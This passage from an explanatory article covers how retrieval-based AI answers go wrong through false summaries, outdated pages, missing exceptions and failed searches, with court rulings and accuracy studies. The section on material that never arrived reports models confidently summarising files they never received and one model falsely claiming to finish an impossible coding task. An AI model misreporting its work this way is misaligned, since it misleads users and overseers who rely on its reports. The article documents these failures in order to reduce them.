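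None of the experiments above measures whether attribution helps readers judge answers better. Some readers may take any named source as an endorsement, much as participants in Ding and colleagues' study trusted answers with links more even when the links were random. Attributing every sentence would also be as tiresome as constant hedging. Attribution seems most useful where a claim rests on a single source, the sources disagree, or the reader might act on the answer.

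### Who is responsible for a false summary?

A German court has considered whether links to sources protect the company behind an AI-generated answer. On May 28, 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction against Google over false statements in its AI Overviews. In January, searches for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced summaries that called the publisher a scam and said it lured customers into subscriptions and frequently changed its name.

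The error in this case came from the summary, not the sources. The summary had joined information about separate companies. The first page listed was a law firm's warning about another business and didn't mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the two. A support check could catch this kind of error. The court held that Google could have compared the summary with the pages behind it, and noted that Google had not done so even after the publisher complained.

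*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that under German law, an ordinary search engine is liable for the content of its results only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. But a court held Google directly liable for an AI Overview because the feature composes its own statements. Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that users have little reason to check, since the summary reads as a complete answer and gives no sign that it may be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every link.

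The ruling doesn't settle whether the same reasoning applies to a summary that accurately repeats a false page. The court argued that the publisher could not sue the linked websites because they had never made the accusations. That argument fails if a page did make them. The court also argued that the system organises and evaluates the results in its own words, and this could still apply. A summary that attributes the claim to the page might be easier to defend than one that adopts it, but the court did not have such a summary before it.

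Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider the broader question of liability for AI-generated statements in a different case, in which a higher regional court in Hamm has allowed an appeal.

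## What happens when sources are outdated or incomplete?

A retrieved page that was accurate when it was written can still lead a model to a wrong answer, because the facts may have changed since then or the page may contain only part of what the question requires. Comparing sources can expose a page that was never true, but it is less helpful for finding outdated or incomplete ones. Several old pages may agree because they were all once correct, and a page that omits an exception doesn't contradict anything.

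### Why a search returns old pages

Suppose a company has replaced its chief executive, and a collection holds last year's and this year's pages about its management, identical except for the name. For the question "Who is the chief executive?", a word-based index scores both pages the same, and an embedding index scores them almost the same. A page's date is usually stored in a separate field that neither index uses.

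In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often old and new versions compete in this way. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and picked out sentences in which a fact had changed. Language models then wrote a question for each change, with the current and outdated answers, for a total of 96,124 questions. A mock search engine held 219,463 documents, including old and new versions of the articles. The table shows how often its results included a document with each answer.

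| Ranking | Current answer in top 5 | Outdated answer in top 5 | Current answer in top 50 | Outdated answer in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By words only | 87.1% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| By words and date | 70.2% | 49.5% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Without dates, the search found the outdated version slightly more often than the current one. The second method lowers a page's score as the page ages, following a bell curve. In its simplest form, the search engine multiplies the score by

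weight = exp(−age² / 2s²)

where the developer chooses s. If s is one year, a one-year-old page keeps 61% of its score, a two-year-old page 14% and a three-year-old page 1%.

Date weighting removed many outdated results from the top five, but it also removed the current version for about one question in six, probably because it favours every newer page, including those that don't answer the question. Embedding models that were better at finding current passages also found more outdated ones.

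Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their outdated documents are mostly earlier versions of the same articles. On the web, an old news story and a new one usually differ in more than one name, so a search engine may separate them more easily.

### What one outdated passage does to an answer

Ouyang and colleagues also gave passages directly to three open models from 2024. They included the current date and each passage's date in the prompt, and told the models to prefer the newest information. Each test in the table used three passages, one of which contained the current answer. The models abstained on the remaining questions.

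| The other two passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that don't help | 93% right, 4% wrong | 89% right, 5% wrong | 77% right, 4% wrong |
| One outdated, one that doesn't help, sorted by relevance | 81% right, 14% wrong | 67% right, 19% wrong | 54% right, 20% wrong |
| The same, newest first | 88% right, 9% wrong | 70% right, 21% wrong | 41% right, 35% wrong |
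| The same, oldest first | 74% right, 20% wrong | 62% right, 22% wrong | 64% right, 12% wrong |

Replacing one unhelpful passage with an outdated one more than tripled every model's wrong answers. The models showed some uncertainty by abstaining more often, but most of the answers that had been correct became wrong answers rather than abstentions.

Sorting the passages by date helped one model and harmed another. Llama 70B did best with the newest passage first, and Qwen with the newest last. When Ouyang and colleagues put the newest first and added four more unhelpful passages, Qwen answered 38% of questions correctly and 41% incorrectly. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, Qwen would have scored better by always abstaining. A developer therefore can't copy the best order from one model to another without testing it.

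The prompt included the dates, so the models' difficulty was in using them. Ouyang and colleagues tested separately whether each model could recognise the current passage as current and the outdated one as outdated. Llama 70B answered wrongly 4% of the time when it got both judgements right, 36% when it correctly judged only the outdated passage, and 73% when it got both wrong.

An outdated page can be worse than no page. The three models often responded that they did not know the answer when the search returned neither version of the page, but they frequently gave the old answer with confidence when it returned only the outdated version. Newer and larger models may handle dates better, but the experiment gives reason not to rely on instructing a model to prefer recent information.

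### Outdated answers from released chatbots

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest study of chatbots' news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problems were poor sourcing (31% of answers), inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%), and an answer could have more than one.

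The study describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but doesn't give a separate rate for it. Its examples show two different causes. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, more than a month after his death. It cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which does not contain the claim, so the answer presumably came from the model's memory. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. In that case the source itself was outdated, so a support checker would not be expected to flag the claim.

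Assistants struggled most with questions about changing events. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants mixed early estimates with later counts, sometimes without saying which was which.

These products have since changed. Even then, in a comparison limited to the BBC's own answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% six months later. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026. A different study by the company Forum AI, covered in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), suggests that the problem persists, but it doesn't repeat the EBU's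 test.

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined how leading models' answers change from day to day by asking them the same questions daily for ten weeks. It then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The criteria included whether an answer was up to date, communicated uncertainty, and stayed materially the same over time.

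Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods around the sensitive subjects. But some presented old information as current or failed to reflect a change in a policy or figure. An answer could also be wrong one day and right the next, which Full Fact calls a "confidence problem". Someone who asks once can't see this variation, and a system that samples ten answers to estimate its internal confidence might not detect it either, because all ten could draw on the same outdated page.

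The consumer organisation Which? found similar errors in financial advice. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT directed people who were looking for lost pensions to a service that no longer existed.

### When the source is newer than the model's memory

A model can also make the reverse mistake and reject a true report because its training data ended before the event. This error seems rarer, since the models in ClashEval usually followed a correct passage. But the study of parametric and contextual knowledge found that models most resisted the text they were given when it concerned disputed facts or changing facts, and a newer source matters most for the latter. Neither study measured how often released assistants reject recent news.

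The EBU and BBC report includes a May 2025 answer in which Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. In another answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini said that they had not been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP got a very similar reply, with no sources.

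A few examples can't show how often this happens, and outdated memory is only the most likely explanation for them. The astronaut answer is still worse than an ordinary outdated answer because it tells users who are right that they are confused. A system can reduce this risk by giving the model today's date and the date its training data ended. If a reliable page was written after the training data ended and contradicts the model's memory of something that can change, the obvious explanation is that the fact has changed.

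### Four gaps in the evidence

Even an up-to-date search can miss information needed for the answer. The table lists four hypothetical ways this could happen with the question about *To Serve and Protect*.

| What is missing | Example | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| The document | No page in the collection covers the series | Pages about other series |
| An exception | A page names a station, but a note at the bottom says that it showed only repeats | The passage with the name, without the note |
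| A link in a chain | One page names the company that bought the series, but none says which station it owned | Half of the reasoning |
| The search itself | The search service timed out | An empty list with no error message |

Documents are often missing for breaking news because people ask about events before anyone has published a reliable account. Full Fact lists mistakes that chatbots made before its fact-checkers had published articles on the subject.

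A search is more likely to miss a necessary passage when a question takes more steps to answer. Suppose it finds each passage 87% of the time, the rate at which the word-based search in *HoH* found the current version. If finding one passage doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the search finds both passages for a two-step question 76% of the time and all three for a three-step question 66% of the time. The model can fill a gap if it learned the missing fact in training, but otherwise it may guess.

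When sources state a general rule but omit an exception, a model has no visible gap to detect, because the rule seems to answer the question by itself. A gap is visible when the retrieved pages are irrelevant or contain only part of the chain of facts needed for an answer.

### A rule without its exception

Suppose an online shop's policy says on its first page that customers can return any item within 30 days for a full refund. Several paragraphs later, under "Hygiene", it says the shop does not take back in-ear products once the customer breaks the seal. The retrieval system has split the policy into 100-word passages. A customer writes, "I bought earphones last week and opened them, but I don't like the sound. Can I get a refund?"

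The search returns the passage with the 30-day rule and another about payment times. The passage on hygiene contains neither "refund" nor "earphones", so it ranks too low. The model answers:

"The shop gives a full refund on any item returned within 30 days. You bought your earphones last week, so you are within that period. The money will reach your account within five working days."

The retrieved text supports the first and last sentences, and the customer's message supports the second. A support checker would pass all three, yet the customer can't get a refund. A sufficiency check would probably pass the text too, because it contains enough for a plausible answer. Sampling more answers wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all follow the same rule, and the model's internal confidence would be high. If a tenth of customers ask about products with an exception and the search finds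 the exception 60% of the time, about 4% of all answers would be wrong even if every claim in them passed the checker.

Real assistants make mistakes of this kind, though we can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the search missed the exception or the model left it out. When Which? asked about passengers' rights after a cancelled or delayed flight, Copilot wrongly answered that they are always entitled to a full refund. In Full Fact's benchmark, several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

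The EBU and BBC study classed omissions like these as missing context. Copilot had significant problems of this kind in 23% of its answers and the other three assistants in about 10%. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot's short answers were the likely reason. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Its source listed 219 events, but only 29 had enough information to be investigated, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's answer suggests a share of 11%, but the share among the events investigated was 86%.

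Better searching catches some missing exceptions. The system can retrieve the whole section or document around a matching passage, and it can run a second search for limits on the rule it found, using phrases such as "returns not accepted". The model's own knowledge can guide this search even if it isn't reliable enough to state as fact. For example, a model that has learned that many shops refuse to take back opened earphones has a reason to look for such a rule before promising a refund. If the second search finds nothing, the model can still describe the 30-day rule as a general one and advise the customer to check for exceptions.

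### Why "no source found" doesn't mean "false"

When a search finds no support for a claim, the claim becomes less likely, but by how much depends on the collection. Let p be the chance that the claim is true before the search, and c the chance that the search would find support if it were true. Assume that the search never finds support for a false claim. After an empty search,

chance that the claim is true = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

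For a claim that starts at 50%, this gives the following results.

| Chance of finding support if the claim is true | Chance that the claim is true after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in a complete staff directory | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10%, as in a few general web pages | 47% |
| 0%, because the search failed | 50% |

If a complete company directory has no entry for a person, that is good evidence that the person doesn't work there. Finding no mention of them on a handful of web pages is very weak evidence, and a failed search is no evidence at all. The claim that copper horse armor is worthless in *Minecraft* came from a model using a collection that predated the item as if it were complete.

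A system needs different wording for different search outcomes. If it finds no match in a complete source, it can say "The directory lists no such person." If it has searched only some pages, it can say "I found nothing about this in the pages I searched," which leaves open whether the claim is true. If the search fails, it can say "The search did not work," so that the reader knows they can try again. It should call a claim false only when a source contradicts it or a complete source lacks it.

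### Answers about material that never arrived

A model receives only text, so if the software around it drops a file without adding an error message, the prompt may contain nothing but a request to summarise "the attached report". *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to the AI model Claude, lists common causes: an upload fails, a scanned document has no text that the software can extract, a long file exceeds the input limit, or a link leads to a login page. The model can then write a plausible summary from the filename, the request and its general knowledge.

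OpenAI tested a similar situation by deleting the images from questions about images. By Hetzscholdt's account, its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5, released later in 2025, did so 9% of the time. The drop shows that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, but progress since then has been uneven. Hetzscholdt also cites an outside test in which the newer GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, though this rate isn't comparable with those from the image test because the tasks differ.

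Prompting the model to report missing material may help, because noticing a missing file probably requires much less self-knowledge than estimating the chance that an answer is right.

Accuracy tests can fail to reveal that a source is missing. The Decoder describes a study in which researchers gave GPT-5.1 visual questions without the images. The model scored higher when the prompt didn't indicate that an image was missing than when the researchers told it to guess. A model can often work out the answer from the wording of the question, so a right answer doesn't prove that it processed the image. Its written reasoning doesn't prove this either, since it may describe details of a picture the model never received. The same probably applies to documents, especially well-known ones that a model can partly recall.

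Search may even have made chatbots less likely to acknowledge missing information. The EBU and BBC report cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they adopted web search. NewsGuard considers this one cause of a rise in false answers. In the EBU and BBC study, the assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions.

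### Dating the evidence

The best way to handle old versions is to remove them from the search index before anyone searches. A company that keeps every edition of its staff handbook can index only the current one and archive the others for questions about the past. This avoids the trade-off in *HoH*, but it requires someone to keep track of which document replaces which, and nobody does that for the open web.

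The usual way to handle outdated sources is to filter or weight pages by date, and how strictly to do this should depend on the question. A strict filter makes sense for tax rates or the holder of an office. For someone's birthplace, it would only discard good pages. A page's date can also mislead, because correcting a spelling mistake may give an old page a new date without anyone checking its facts.

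The answer can also state how old its evidence is. In 2025, an answer could not truthfully say "A vaccine trial is under way in Oxford," but it could say "A 2006 BBC article reported a vaccine trial in Oxford," which few readers would have mistaken for current news. For the Myanmar earthquake, an answer could give the death toll with the date of the count and label the early forecast as a forecast. A program can copy the date from the page's record, so the model doesn't have to estimate it.

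A source's date seems worth including whenever the answer could have changed since the source was published. The date turns a claim about the present into one about the past, which is all the source can support. Readers still can't tell from the date whether the answer has changed, and those who skip citations may skip dates too.

### Reporting what the search did not find

A system can also tell the reader what it looked for and didn't find, as in "I searched the shop's returns policy and found no rule about opened earphones." If the search had missed the hygiene rule, this sentence would still be accurate, and the customer would know what to ask the shop. Reporting every unsuccessful search would make the answer hard to find, so the system should mention only gaps that could change the conclusion.

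A report of what a search found has to come from a record of the search, because a model that can invent a summary of a missing file can also invent a search. For each request, the software should log whether the search ran, whether it returned an error, how many documents it found, and how much of their text reached the model. The system can then enforce simple rules, such as blocking any summary of a file that did not arrive and asking the user to upload it again.

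Hetzscholdt's essay recommends telling users what the system actually read and requiring answers to quote their source. A program can then search for the exact quote in the text that reached the model, and if the file was empty, no quote will match. These checks need no judgement about meaning, so they should be far more reliable than a support checker. But they can't catch a missing exception, because the search succeeded and the quotes are genuine.

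Developers can test a system by deleting evidence, much as OpenAI deleted images. They can remove a document, an exception to a rule or one link in a chain of evidence, or disconnect the search service, and count how often the system reports the gap. They should also run the same questions with everything in place, because a system that always reports a gap would pass the deletion tests. A missing exception will probably be the hardest gap to detect, because the remaining text looks complete.
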